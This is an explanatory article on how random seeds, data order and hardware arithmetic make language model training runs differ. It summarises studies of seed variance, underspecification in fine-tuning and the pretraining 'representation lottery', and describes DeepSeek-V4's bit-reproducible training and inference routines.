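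Comparing data-seeds 1 to 3 with the ordinary seeds of the same number does not isolate the effect of initialisation, because the models in each pair also differ in data order. Each data-seed model is supposed to share a data order with the ordinary seed of the same number. Tang and colleagues also checked this, by comparing which embedding rows had not changed in the first few steps. These rows belong to rare tokens that had not yet appeared in any batch, so they depend on the data order. The unchanged rows in data-seeds 1 to 3 did not match those in seeds 1 to 3.

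The released 160-million-weight models therefore include no pair that differs only in initial weights. The closest pairs are Rerun1234 with either wc1 or wc2, since all three models share the same data order, training program and type of hardware. Rounding differences could still add to the effect of the initial weights in these pairs, and two new initialisations are too few to show how much that effect usually varies.

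## How much loss and benchmark scores vary between seeds

The released Pythia models cannot be used to separate the effect of initial weights from that of data order, but an experiment with a similar-sized model separated their effects on the loss. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models with 300 million weights on 200 million tokens of web text, going over the text 16 times. Only the initial weights and the data order were random. They varied both across five models, only the initial weights across another five, and only the data order across a further five.

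The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both initialisation and data order varied, 0.0076 when only initialisation varied and 0.0072 when only data order varied. The paper's fitted curve predicts a loss of about 3.60 for a model this size, so two runs typically differ by a fraction of one percent.

### Why the two sources do not add up

If initialisation and data order caused independent errors, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) would add, and the standard deviation with both varying would be √(0.0076² + 0.0072²), or 0.0105. The measured value was only 0.0082. Varying initialisation alone produced 86% of the variance seen when both varied, and varying data order alone produced 77%.

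This could happen if the effect of an initialisation depends on the order of the data that follows. Suppose that

loss = average + A(initialisation) + B(order) + C(initialisation, order)

where A is how well an initialisation does on average over all orders, B is the same for an order, and C is the luck of a particular combination. A new initialisation changes A and C, and a new order changes B and C, so adding the two variances counts C twice. Solving for the three parts gives 23% of the variance for A, 14% for B and 63% for C. On this reading, an initialisation that does well with one data order would lose most of its advantage with another. That fits the sensitivity of image classifiers to tiny early changes.

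Five runs per condition are too few to establish this. If the losses follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation estimated from five runs is 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. For 0.0082, the interval is 0.0049 to 0.024, which includes the 0.0105 expected from independent errors. The small difference between 0.0076 and 0.0072 is even weaker evidence, because with five runs each, one standard deviation would have to be about three times the other for the difference to be clear. Estimating a standard deviation with a standard error of 10% takes about 50 runs. Earlier results from image classifiers, which showed the same pattern, are stronger evidence.

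Kim, Kotha and colleagues also combined the predictions of several runs, which helps only if the runs make different errors. Varying only the initialisation or only the data order gave most of the benefit, with data order helping slightly more. As they added more runs, the combined loss approached 3.34, about 0.26 below that of a single model. The individual runs' losses differed by only about 0.01, so runs with similar losses can make very different predictions.

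### Benchmark scores

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained a transformer with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, using eight seeds. Some benchmark scores varied by several percentage points between seeds.

| Test | Task | Variation between seeds, in points |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | predict the last word of a passage | up to 4 |
| BoolQ | answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | up to 3 |
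| Other standard tests | mostly multiple choice | 1 to 3 |
| FDA | extract facts from regulatory documents | up to 9 |
| SWDE | extract facts from web pages | up to 8 |
| Other tests with generated answers | mostly answer questions about a text | 3 to 5 |

Scores on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of a short description, varied less between seeds, as did perplexity on WikiText. Substantial variation remained when the data order stayed fixed and only the initialisation changed. Allen-Zhu concludes that many comparisons at this scale are unreliable, because a reported gain of 2 points may come from the seed.

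Two studies of larger models found smaller variation in average scores. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested a short training phase on artificial sequences, such as interleaved brackets, before ordinary pretraining. They trained models with 3 billion weights on 21 billion tokens, using three seeds with the extra phase and three without. The three models without it averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 over ten benchmarks. Their scores on individual tests varied more, by 0.7 points on HellaSwag, 1.3 on LAMBADA and 2.0 on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. Their overall scores on BLiMP, which tests grammar, ranged from 79.7 to 81.3, but their scores on its quantifier section ranged from 72.4 to 79.3.

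Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, compared four ways of selecting training documents, including a filter that favours documents whose word frequencies resemble those of the benchmarks. They applied each method to two sources of text. For each of the eight combinations, they trained models with three seeds at each of two sizes, 1.34 and 3.33 billion weights, on 70 billion tokens.

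For the average of the seven tasks that the filter targeted, the standard deviation ranged from 0.08 to 0.56 points in the smaller models and from 0.03 to 0.34 in the larger ones. For the average of four other tasks, including LAMBADA and BoolQ, it ranged from 0.23 to 1.37 in the smaller models and from 0.09 to 0.53 in the larger ones. Estimates from three runs are very rough, but averaging the variances over the eight groups gives a steadier one. The typical standard deviation was then 0.40 points in the smaller models and 0.21 in the larger ones on the targeted tasks, and 0.76 and 0.37 on the others. The larger models varied about half as much, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

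### Why the loss can be steadier than the scores

Loss is averaged over many more predictions than a benchmark score. Kim, Kotha and colleagues measured it on about 4 million tokens, while a benchmark may have only a thousand questions. Suppose only one of two runs answers correctly on 20% of 1,000 questions, and on each of those 200 questions it is equally likely to be either run. The gap between their scores then has a standard deviation of √200, or about 14 questions, which is 1.4 percentage points. With 10,000 questions, about the size of HellaSwag, it would be 0.45 points.

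Near-ties add to this, because they can flip an answer with little effect on the loss, as in the perturbed models.

LAMBADA has about 5,000 passages, so answers changing independently between seeds probably cannot explain all of the variation in its scores. A seed may also shift many answers in the same direction. On BoolQ, for example, a slight bias towards "yes" would change the answers to many questions where "yes" and "no" score almost equally. In tests with generated answers, small models often fail to understand the prompt, so Allen-Zhu also used versions that repeat the text and question.

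A benchmark may also depend on a skill that matters for very few tokens. If the loss on 1% of tokens rises by 0.2, the average loss rises by 0.002, which is well within the usual variation between seeds. Equal loss is therefore weak evidence of equal ability. Models with similar loss can also respond differently to fine-tuning.

### Why the studies report different amounts of variation

Part of the disagreement comes from the use of different statistics. The gap between the best and worst of eight runs is on average about 2.8 standard deviations, compared with 1.7 for three runs. If the 4 points on LAMBADA are the gap between the best and worst of eight runs, the standard deviation is about 1.4 points, which is twice the 0.7 that Yamaguchi and colleagues found on the same test.

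Yamaguchi and colleagues also averaged each score over six checkpoints from the second half of training. This reduces the step-to-step variation within a run, which can be large. In one comparison with smaller models, the extra training phase seemed to raise the BLiMP score by 2.93 points at the last checkpoint, but the average effect over six checkpoints was −0.28 points. In six of twelve such comparisons, the BLiMP effect had a different sign at the last checkpoint than in the average over checkpoints. The effect on the ten-benchmark average had the same sign by both measures in all twelve comparisons.

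Averaging over tasks reduces the variation further. If ten scores vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1 point, their average has a standard deviation of about 0.32 points.

Allen-Zhu also used smaller batches, of about 200,000 tokens, while Yamaguchi and colleagues used 2.1 million. They suggest that large batches, which make the gradient less noisy, helped keep their results stable. But the models in the two studies differed in size, data and learning rate as well, so comparing them doesn't show how much batch size mattered.

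### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether recipe A gives a lower loss than recipe B, and runs of each have a standard deviation σ. With n runs of each recipe, the standard error of the difference between their average losses is σ·√(2/n). For a true difference Δ to equal at least two standard errors,

n ≥ 8σ²/Δ²

With σ = 0.0082 and Δ = 0.01, this gives 5.4, so each recipe needs six runs, or twelve in all.

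Even then, the developer could easily miss the difference, because its measured value also varies and would exceed two standard errors only about 54% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes 11 runs of each recipe. The table applies the same calculation to other differences, using the standard deviations that Kim, Chung and colleagues measured for models with 1.34 billion weights trained on unfiltered FineWeb-Edu text.

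| Measure | Standard deviation | True difference | Runs per recipe for two standard errors | Runs per recipe for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.0082 | 0.02 | 2 | 3 |
| Loss | 0.0082 | 0.01 | 6 | 11 |
| Loss | 0.0082 | 0.005 | 22 | 44 |
| Average of seven targeted tasks | 0.41 points | 1 point | 2 | 3 |
| Average of four other tasks | 1.06 points | 1 point | 9 | 19 |

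These figures treat the standard deviation as known, which makes the smallest numbers optimistic. The interval around 0.0082 is wide enough that the figure of six runs could be anywhere from 2 to 45.

With one run of each recipe, the standard error of the difference is 0.0116, which is larger than the 0.01 effect. If A is truly better by 0.01, B will still come out ahead about 19% of the time. If the recipes are equally good, their results will differ by at least 0.01 about 39% of the time. A single pair of runs can support a claim only about a difference of roughly 0.023 or more, and only if the developer already knows how much such runs vary, because one run of each recipe gives no estimate of that variation.

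Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained new models partly on text generated by an earlier model. Using two different earlier models gave losses of 3.43 and 3.44, which they reasonably did not treat as a significant difference. The document filter had a much larger effect on one source of text, where it raised the smaller models' average on the targeted tasks from 58.85 to 62.49, a gain of about ten standard errors with three seeds each. The average on the other four tasks fell from 46.57 to 46.22, well within the noise.

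Reporting the best of several runs biases scores upward. Allen-Zhu reports each architecture's best score on each test over two learning rates for ordinary transformers and three for the alternatives. If the learning rates work equally well, the best of two scores is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the true mean, and the best of three is 0.85 above it. The alternatives therefore get a small advantage from the extra attempt.

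### Pairing runs by seed

A developer can sometimes save runs by giving both recipes the same seeds and comparing them within each seed. If the paired results have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the average difference is

σ·√(2(1 − ρ)/n)

When ρ = 0.5, pairing halves the number of runs needed for a given precision. Pairing has no benefit when ρ is zero and makes the estimate less precise when ρ is negative.

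Yamaguchi and colleagues compared models with and without an extra training phase, pairing them by seed. The extra phase raised the ten-benchmark average by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points in the three pairs. Pairing reduced the standard error of the average gain from 0.18 to 0.07. But on a test of how well the models retrieve a list of words from earlier in the text, the loss changed by −0.073, +0.014 and −0.040, and pairing raised the standard error of the average change from 0.020 to 0.025. Three pairs are too few to measure the correlation between paired models well, so neither result shows how much pairing usually helps.

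The sensitivity of training is a reason to expect little benefit from pairing. Based on the rough division of variance above, two runs of the 300-million-weight model that share only their data order would have a correlation of 0.14. That would reduce the number of runs needed per recipe from six to five. Different architectures may not be able to share initial weights at all, because their layers have different shapes. Allen-Zhu gave every architecture the same seed, so they all read the same data in the same order, but this could not remove the rest of the variation.

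### When repeating a run costs too much

One pretraining run of the 3-billion-weight model took Yamaguchi and colleagues about 1,136 GPU hours, so twelve runs would take over 13,000. They repeated only the configuration that their conclusions depended on most and trained each of the others once. This assumes that the other configurations vary by a similar amount. There is some reason to doubt this, since the groups in the document-selection study varied by quite different amounts even at the same model size.

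Another approach is to train several small models and extrapolate. Kim, Kotha and colleagues fitted a curve to the losses of four model sizes to estimate the loss of an infinitely large model. That estimate varied by up to 0.02 across three seeds, so extrapolating can magnify the noise in individual runs.

Allen-Zhu used artificial tasks that each test one ability, such as following a chain of links. A small change to the architecture doubled or quadrupled the length of chain that a model could follow, an effect far too large to attribute to ordinary seed noise. Measuring the gain on ordinary text takes larger pretraining runs.

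For the largest models, researchers often have only one run of each version. Kim, Chung and colleagues tested their filter in the second stage of training a model with 30 billion weights. The filtered version scored 48.81% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The standard version scored 48.64% after training on about ten times as many tokens in that stage. The researchers interpret this as a match rather than an improvement, but one run of each cannot establish even a close match, because variation between seeds could hide a real difference.

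None of these four studies repeated a run with more than 3.33 billion weights, so they cannot show whether the variation keeps shrinking in much larger models. They also cannot show how often a large run fails outright, as two of the ten largest PolyPythias runs did. Even three seeds would reveal little about rare failures. If one run in ten fails, three runs will all succeed 73% of the time.

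## 278 models with similar loss that fine-tune differently

Models with similar loss can respond very differently to inputs unlike their training data, even after the same fine-tuning. Earlier studies had found this kind of variation but not its cause. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers that differed only in their seeds, then fine-tuned each on the same new task. They also looked for the cause of the variation by copying one run's internal activity into another.

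### Equal test scores, different rules

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned one pretrained BERT model 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small added classifier. On the standard test, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and on average two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of examples.

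The next test used sentence pairs designed to expose a shortcut. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that relies on shared words will predict that it does. Accuracy on swaps like this ranged from 0% to 66% across the runs, where guessing would give 50%. The shortcut works on most ordinary examples, so the training data do little to correct it.

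D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. The earlier linear models that fitted the same training example but disagreed on a new input are a small case of this. If a shortcut were the best fit to the data, every run should learn it and fail in the same way. Large differences between runs suggest that the data did not determine whether a model would learn the shortcut.

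D'Amour and colleagues also showed that the pretraining seed matters. They pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times on the task of deciding which person a pronoun refers to. All 100 models had a test accuracy between 96.0% and 96.5%. But they differed in how closely their gender associations for professions matched the actual share of women in each profession, with correlations ranging from 0.26 to 0.51. Models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar correlations, and a model's test accuracy barely predicted its correlation.

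In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues compared initialisation with data order. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Every valid string in the training data was properly nested, and every invalid one had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could classify them all correctly by checking the nesting or just by counting. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. On strings such as "))((", which have equal counts but bad nesting, 66 models accepted every string and 28 rejected at least 90% of them.

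Much of that difference came from the number of layers, since 61 of the 66 had only one. Among models with the same settings, initialisation and data order had about equal influence. Changing either alone could move accuracy on the unfamiliar strings by more than 90 percentage points.

### A map that the model has to work out

Yang and Park took their artificial world from *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026). The world contains 5,075 real cities and 100 invented ones in the Atlantic, all on a flat map. Each city has a random ID number, which gives no clue to its position. The pretraining text consists of statements such as dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728, which gives the distance between two cities in tenths of a degree.

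Seven tasks produce these statements:

- the distance between two cities
- the area of a triangle of cities
- the angle formed by three cities
- the compass direction from one city to another
- whether a city lies inside the outline of a group of others
- the perimeter of a shape with cities at its corners
- whether two lines between cities cross

The text never gives the coordinates of the 5,175 cities, so the model has to combine many statements about them to work out where they are. Half of the examples introduce one to four temporary places with written coordinates, which shows the model how coordinates relate to the answers.

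Each model has six layers and fewer than two million weights, and trains for 656,000 steps. One seed sets its initialisation and another sets its data order. Fine-tuning then adds a task that was not in pretraining, computing the signed angle between two lines. If one line runs east and the other north, the answer is 90° or −90°, depending on which comes first. An answer counts as correct if it is within 10° of the true angle.

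The fine-tuning examples each use four cities, either all from the Americas or all from the rest of the world. The out-of-distribution test mixes the two regions. For example, the model may have to give the angle between a line in South America and a line in Asia. The pretraining examples mixed the regions freely, so the model has had the information it needs to put them on one map. But a model that learned a separate method for each region could do equally well on the fine-tuning examples.

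### Accuracy from 0.07 to 0.50

The final pretraining losses of the 278 runs lie within a 5% band, but their accuracy on the mixed-region test ranges from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 15 runs reach 0.30, and three of those reach 0.40. Another 47 score between 0.205 and 0.30, and the remaining 216 score 0.205 or lower. Yang and Park set the 0.205 threshold just above what models achieve without a shared map. Random guessing scores 0.06, and always giving the most common answer scores 0.10.

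Most of the poor runs still learned the task within each region, where the median accuracy was 0.89. Fine-tuning therefore looks successful unless the developer tests the model on mixed regions.

Runs with lower loss tend to have better accuracy, but the relationship is weak. The correlation is −0.41, so loss accounts for about 17% of the variation in accuracy (0.41² ≈ 0.17). Of the 27 runs with the lowest loss, about a tenth of the total, only two reach an accuracy of 0.30, while 27 runs chosen at random would include one or two.

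Most of the spread in fine-tuned accuracy remains when the losses are matched more closely. For 266 runs, Yang and Park went back to the checkpoint where the loss first reached about 0.96 and fine-tuned from there for half the usual time. Accuracy still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45. It had a correlation of 0.84 with the accuracy from fine-tuning the final checkpoint, so the differences between runs already existed at the earlier checkpoint.

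These scores are the best that each run reached at any time during fine-tuning, and good runs often got worse afterwards. Two that peaked between 0.30 and 0.40 ended at 0.25 to 0.27, and one that peaked above 0.40 ended no higher than 0.23. A developer would need mixed-region examples to know when to stop, so the top scores somewhat overstate what ordinary fine-tuning delivers.

### How much depends on the pretraining seed

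To compare the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models 14 times each, using a different data order every time. The best model scored between 0.34 and 0.45, and the two worst never exceeded 0.10. The scores of a few models in the middle varied much more, with one ranging from 0.09 to 0.31.

The share of the variance due to the pretraining seed is

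σ²(pretraining) / (σ²(pretraining) + σ²(fine-tuning))

where each σ is a standard deviation. For these seven models it was 89.9%. That figure overstates the share for typical runs, because the seven were chosen to span the whole range of scores. With 43 randomly sampled pretraining seeds and ten fine-tuning seeds each, the two standard deviations were 0.036 and 0.021, and the share was 73.6%. The pretraining seed still matters more, but two typical runs differ much less than the range from 0.07 to 0.50 suggests, since most runs are poor.

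### Crossing initialisations with data orders

A good result could come from a good initialisation, a good data order or a good match between them. Yang and Park took ten runs and combined each initialisation with each data order. This gave 100 models: the ten originals and 90 new combinations.

The initialisation and data order from a successful run did not reliably score well when paired with others. The best original run scored 0.41, but its initialisation averaged 0.15 with the other nine data orders, and its data order averaged 0.18 with the other nine initialisations. The best new combination scored 0.36, although its two source runs had scored only 0.30 and 0.25. Across the ten seeds, a run's original score had a correlation of −0.12 with its initialisation's average under other data orders, and 0.02 with its data order's average under other initialisations.

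Of the 90 new combinations, 14 (16%) scored above 0.205 and two (2%) reached 0.30, compared with 22% and 5% of the original 278 runs. Reusing parts of successful runs therefore gave no better results than drawing new seeds. Under the lottery ticket hypothesis, a network's success depends on lucky initial weights, but here the same initial weights gave good results only with a particular data order.

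The grid has only one pretraining run per cell, so it can't show whether a high score came from a good match between initialisation and data order or from noise, such as variation in hardware arithmetic. The grid would look much the same if the same initialisation and data order gave 0.36 once and 0.15 the next time. The correlations are also uncertain because they come from only ten seeds. The 95% confidence interval around −0.12 runs from about −0.70 to 0.55, so an initialisation could still have a moderate effect of its own.

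### Supplying the correct map

Yang and Park suspected that the runs differed in how they represented the cities internally. To test whether a good map would be enough, they gave the models each city's true coordinates throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. A learned linear layer turned the coordinates into 128 numbers, which the program added to the residual stream at the last digit of the city's number in every layer after the first.

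Mixed-region accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.90. As a control, other models received coordinates from the wrong cities, so each city still had its own consistent label but the geometry was wrong. Their accuracy stayed at 0.17, so the benefit came from the correct positions. These models were trained with a slightly different set of tasks and settings, so their scores are comparable with each other but not with those of the 278 runs.

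A correct map is enough for good results on this task, but that does not prove that the lucky runs had better maps. The models given coordinates relied on them instead of working out their own, and their accuracy fell to chance or below when the coordinates were removed at test time. In the 278 runs, mixed-region accuracy had correlations of at most 0.16 with simple measures of the internal maps, including how well one region's layout predicted the other's.

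### Copying activity and copying outputs

The next experiment moved a representation from a successful run, the teacher, into an unsuccessful one, the recipient. The recipient first continued training on ordinary pretraining text with the loss

‖h₅(x; θ) − h₅(x; θ_teacher)‖²

where h₅ is the internal activity after the fifth layer for text x. It then learned the new task with this loss still switched on. The loss compares activity number by number, so the recipient also has to adopt the teacher's arrangement of directions, which normally differs from seed to seed.

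For comparison, Yang and Park trained the same recipients to match the teacher's next-token probabilities instead. The table gives mixed-region accuracy. The last column is for a model whose pretraining text never related the Americas to the rest of the world.

| Method | Recipient A | Recipient B | Regions kept apart in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.096 | 0.075 | 0.080 |
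| Copying outputs | 0.073 | 0.073 | 0.078 |
| Copying outputs, five times the weight | 0.110 | 0.104 | not given |
| Copying internal activity | 0.280 | 0.271 | 0.320 |

Copying the outputs did bring the models' predictions closer. For recipient A, the KL divergence from the teacher fell from 0.060 to 0.026. But the models' predictions on this text were already similar, so there was little left to copy, and what remained did not help with the new task. Copying outputs can pass on hidden traits between models that share an initialisation, but these models had different initialisations.

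In the last column, none of the 30 fine-tuning runs from models with separated regions scored above 0.20. Training such models on mixed-region statements after pretraining did not help, and none of those 25 runs passed the 0.205 limit. Training them to copy a teacher's activity did help, even though the fine-tuning examples still never mixed the regions.

The copying has to continue during fine-tuning. When Yang and Park stopped it after the first stage, recipient A reached 0.20 and then fell back to 0.13, and recipient B reached only 0.10. Ordinary fine-tuning evidently undoes much of what the first stage does.

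The fifth layer is the second to last, so a perfect copy would reproduce everything the teacher computes before its final layer. The experiment shows that something in the first five layers makes the difference, but not which part. Yang and Park acknowledge that they did not find the property that makes a representation good. The teacher had scored at least 0.40, so even the full procedure recovered only part of the benefit.

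### Runs that can learn without changing their maps

Poor runs can fit the fine-tuning examples because training can freely change their internal activity. Across the 278 runs, models whose weights changed more in total tended to have lower mixed-region accuracy (a correlation of −0.40). Yang and Park therefore repeated fine-tuning with a penalty on changes to each model's own layer-five activity, a method they call representation regularisation.

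With the penalty, many runs could no longer learn the task even within a region. Within-region accuracy ranged from 0.10 to 0.86, and its correlation with mixed-region accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.67. Within-region accuracy could therefore help identify good runs without any mixed-region examples. In about 95% of pairs made up of one run that generalised and one that did not, the run that generalised had the higher within-region accuracy. A developer could use this measure to choose between several pretrained models. A linear probe that reads the answer from a model before fine-tuning takes less compute but is a weaker predictor. The 27 runs it ranked highest included seven of the 15 good ones.

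When 274 different teachers each passed their activity to one recipient, the recipient's accuracy correlated at 0.70 with the teachers' scores under the penalty. In a smaller test with 29 teachers, the gains correlated at −0.21 with the teachers' scores in ordinary fine-tuning. Copying therefore seems to transfer how well a model learns when its representation doesn't change. This is only part of what decides the original lottery, because ordinary fine-tuning also depends on how much training disturbs the representation.

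### The same test on Pythia

Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment with the ten Pythia seeds at 160 and 410 million weights. They fine-tuned the models on invented facts about 400 people, 60 cities and 20 countries. The text gave everyone's city and every city's country, but included the question of which country a person lives in for only 240 people. They tested the models on this question for the other 160 people, so the models had to combine two facts. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.05.

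In ordinary fine-tuning, the ten seeds scored from 0.21 to 0.32 at the smaller size and from 0.30 to 0.54 at the larger. The larger models include the two runs that went wrong in pretraining, which may explain some of the spread at that size.

Weak seeds then learned the facts while matching the activity of a strong seed's pretrained model. That model had not been trained on the invented people, so matching its activity could not supply the answers. In the control, each weak seed matched its own earlier activity.

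| Recipient | Layers copied | Ordinary fine-tuning | Control | Copying a strong seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 10 of 12 | 0.222 | 0.256 | 0.403 |
| Pythia-410M, first | 20 or 22 of 24 | 0.278 | 0.34–0.42 | 0.47–0.56 |
| Pythia-410M, second | 20 or 22 of 24 | 0.370 | 0.31–0.37 | 0.48–0.55 |

Copying from earlier layers did little or no better than the control, and in some settings did worse. Once again, copying the outputs left accuracy close to that of ordinary fine-tuning, even though the teacher and recipient then matched on 92 to 96% of next tokens.

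This is good evidence that copying deep activity can help real language models, but weaker evidence that the pretraining lottery works the same way in them. Yang and Park chose the teachers by their scores under the penalty, and one of the two larger teachers scored only 0.30 in ordinary fine-tuning, the same as the weakest recipient. The causal tests also involved only three recipients.

### Whether larger models vary as much

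With a small artificial world, researchers can train hundreds of models, know the correct map and change one factor at a time. Such experiments can show that models with equal loss can fine-tune differently and that internal activity can be the reason, but not how often this happens in large language models. The 5% success rate depends on this task, these tiny models and the chosen threshold. The best of the 278 runs scored seven times as high as the worst, while the best Pythia seed scored less than twice as high as the worst.

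More varied training may reduce the differences between models. Park found that models trained on two or three of the map tasks had more similar internal activity than models trained on one, even when the models being compared had no task in common. But the 278 runs all trained on seven tasks and still varied widely in fine-tuning.

Larger models may also vary less between seeds. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) replaced the last attention layer and output layer of pretrained Qwen2.5 models with random weights, using 80 seeds, and retrained them on news text with 10% multiple-choice questions. At 0.5 billion weights, the runs split into a group that learned to answer in the required format and a group that scored near zero. At 1.5 billion, all the runs learned the format. These models kept most of their pretrained weights, so they varied less at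 the start than fully separate runs would.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found a similar pattern in complete pretraining runs. They tested whether the Pythia models could continue a repeated sequence of numbers. With some seeds, the smaller models never learned to do this. The models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned it with all ten seeds, though at different points in training.

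Both results concern fairly easy skills. Zhao and colleagues found the split between success and failure at sizes where a model can only just learn a task. The tasks that a larger model can only just learn are harder, so differences between seeds may move to those tasks as models grow instead of disappearing.

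## DeepSeek-V4 and repeating a training run bit for bit

Developers sometimes want to repeat a training run exactly. Fixing every random seed is not enough, because seeds do not control the order in which the hardware adds numbers. A different order can change the last digits of a sum, and training can turn that small difference into a different model. DeepSeek therefore rewrote many of the basic routines for its V4 models so that the same calculation always gives the same bits.

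### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of leading digits. Double precision keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal digits. Just above 10¹⁶, it can represent only even whole numbers, so 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds back to 10¹⁶. As a result,

(−10¹⁶ + 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1  but  −10¹⁶ + (10¹⁶ + 1) = 0

Language models mostly use shorter formats, where the same thing happens with much smaller numbers. The 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps only eight binary digits, so 256 + 1 rounds to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore leaves 256, but adding the two 1s together first gives 258. GPU routines usually keep their running totals in single precision, which has 24 binary digits, so the errors are smaller but still occur.

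The number of possible results grows quickly with the length of the sum. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a short program adds the same eight numbers, which should total zero, in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals.

### How a GPU changes the order

A GPU splits a long sum among many small processors, or cores. With atomic addition, each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The total includes every part, but the order of addition depends on which cores finish first, so the same program can give different bits on the same input.

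FlashAttention, a widely used family of attention routines, normally works this way when it computes gradients. In *DASH*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated one such calculation ten times with the kind of attention that language models use. The largest difference from a reference result averaged about 0.0005, but it was zero when the order of addition was fixed.

A program can avoid atomic addition by splitting a sum into fixed parts and combining the subtotals in a set order. The result is then repeatable as long as the split stays the same. Adding 1,000 numbers as four groups of 250 can give a different total from adding them as eight groups of 125.

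Changing the number of GPUs can change the split too. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran an 8-billion-weight model on competition mathematics problems, using 1, 2, 4 or 8 GPUs and three batch sizes. They kept the sampling seed the same, but the 12 combinations produced 12 different texts for every problem in one set and an average of 10.85 per problem in another.

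Batch size matters because GPU libraries use different routines for different input shapes. With a large batch, every core has its own sums to compute. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the library splits each sum among several cores. The result for one prompt can therefore depend on how many other prompts the GPU is processing at the same time.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a 235-billion-weight model 1,000 times to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, always choosing the most likely next token. It got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab used routines that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

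Such routines are called batch-invariant. Batch invariance differs from determinism, which only means that repeating the same calculation gives the same bits. A repeated training run uses the same batches, so determinism is enough to reproduce it on the same system. Batch invariance is needed when different programs process the same text in batches of different sizes, as they do in pretraining, reinforcement learning and everyday use.

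### What DeepSeek built

According to *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek aimed both to make training reproducible and to get the same results, bit for bit, in pretraining, post-training and inference (running the finished model). The table lists the operations that needed a new design.

| Operation | Why the order could vary | DeepSeek's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Attention when generating text | the usual method splits one sequence among several cores, depending on the batch | two routines that add in the same order, one using a single core per sequence and one using several |
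| Matrix multiplication | NVIDIA's standard library, cuBLAS, changes its method with batch size | its own library, which avoids splitting sums in most cases |
| Attention gradients | atomic addition | a separate subtotal for each core, then a sum in a fixed order |
| Gradients of the expert layers | several GPUs write to the same memory and compete for positions | a token order fixed in advance and separate memory for each sender |
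| A small multiplication in the residual connections | it has only 24 outputs, so small batches require split sums | separate storage for each part, then a sum in a fixed order |

The attention routine for generating text was difficult because giving each sequence its own core wastes capacity. Suppose a GPU has 132 cores and must process 140 sequences. It handles 132 in the first round and eight in the second, when 124 cores are idle. DeepSeek's second routine spreads each leftover sequence over several cores, but adds the numbers in exactly the order a single core would.

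Only mixture-of-experts models have expert layers, which send each token to a few of many small networks. These networks sit on different GPUs, so gradients arrive from many places at once. Adding the gradients in an order fixed in advance keeps the sum the same regardless of when each one arrives.

DeepSeek also turned off compiler shortcuts that trade accuracy for speed. It rounded some gradients randomly, but this does not prevent exact repetition if the random numbers come from a seeded generator.

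DeepSeek expects these routines to help with debugging, analysing training stability and keeping post-training consistent. If the loss suddenly jumps, developers can return to an earlier checkpoint, reproduce the jump and trace the calculation that caused it. If a deterministic run gives different results the second time, they know to look for faulty hardware or software.

DeepSeek describes the total overhead as minimal and the overhead of batch-invariant text generation as negligible. Its matrix multiplication performs as well as or better than the usual split-sum method in most major cases. The report doesn't give the total overhead as a percentage, so it is hard to compare with that of other methods.

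### What exact repetition costs

Most of the slowdown from making training deterministic comes from computing attention gradients. Qiang and colleagues explain that making other operations deterministic slows them little, because large training batches keep the cores busy without splitting any sums. In FlashAttention's deterministic mode, the cores take turns adding to a shared total, so some have to wait. Qiang and colleagues rearranged the work to shorten the waits, which made a whole transformer block about 5% faster on average than with the standard deterministic mode.

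*FoldAttention* (Achanta, 2026) avoids waiting altogether by rounding each core's part to a whole number on a common scale before adding it. For example, on a scale of 1,000, 0.1234 and 0.5678 become 123 and 568. Whole numbers add exactly, so the total is 691 whichever part arrives first. The real scale is much finer, and the program sets it in advance from an upper limit on the sum, so that the total cannot overflow.

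Reported slowdowns from deterministic computation are easy to misread because some measure extra time and others measure lost throughput, or work done per second. Thinking Machines Lab timed an 8-billion-weight model on 1,000 short answers. Ordinary inference took 26 seconds, the lab's first deterministic version took 55, and an improved version took 42. The improved version took 61.5% more time than ordinary inference, which means 38% less throughput.

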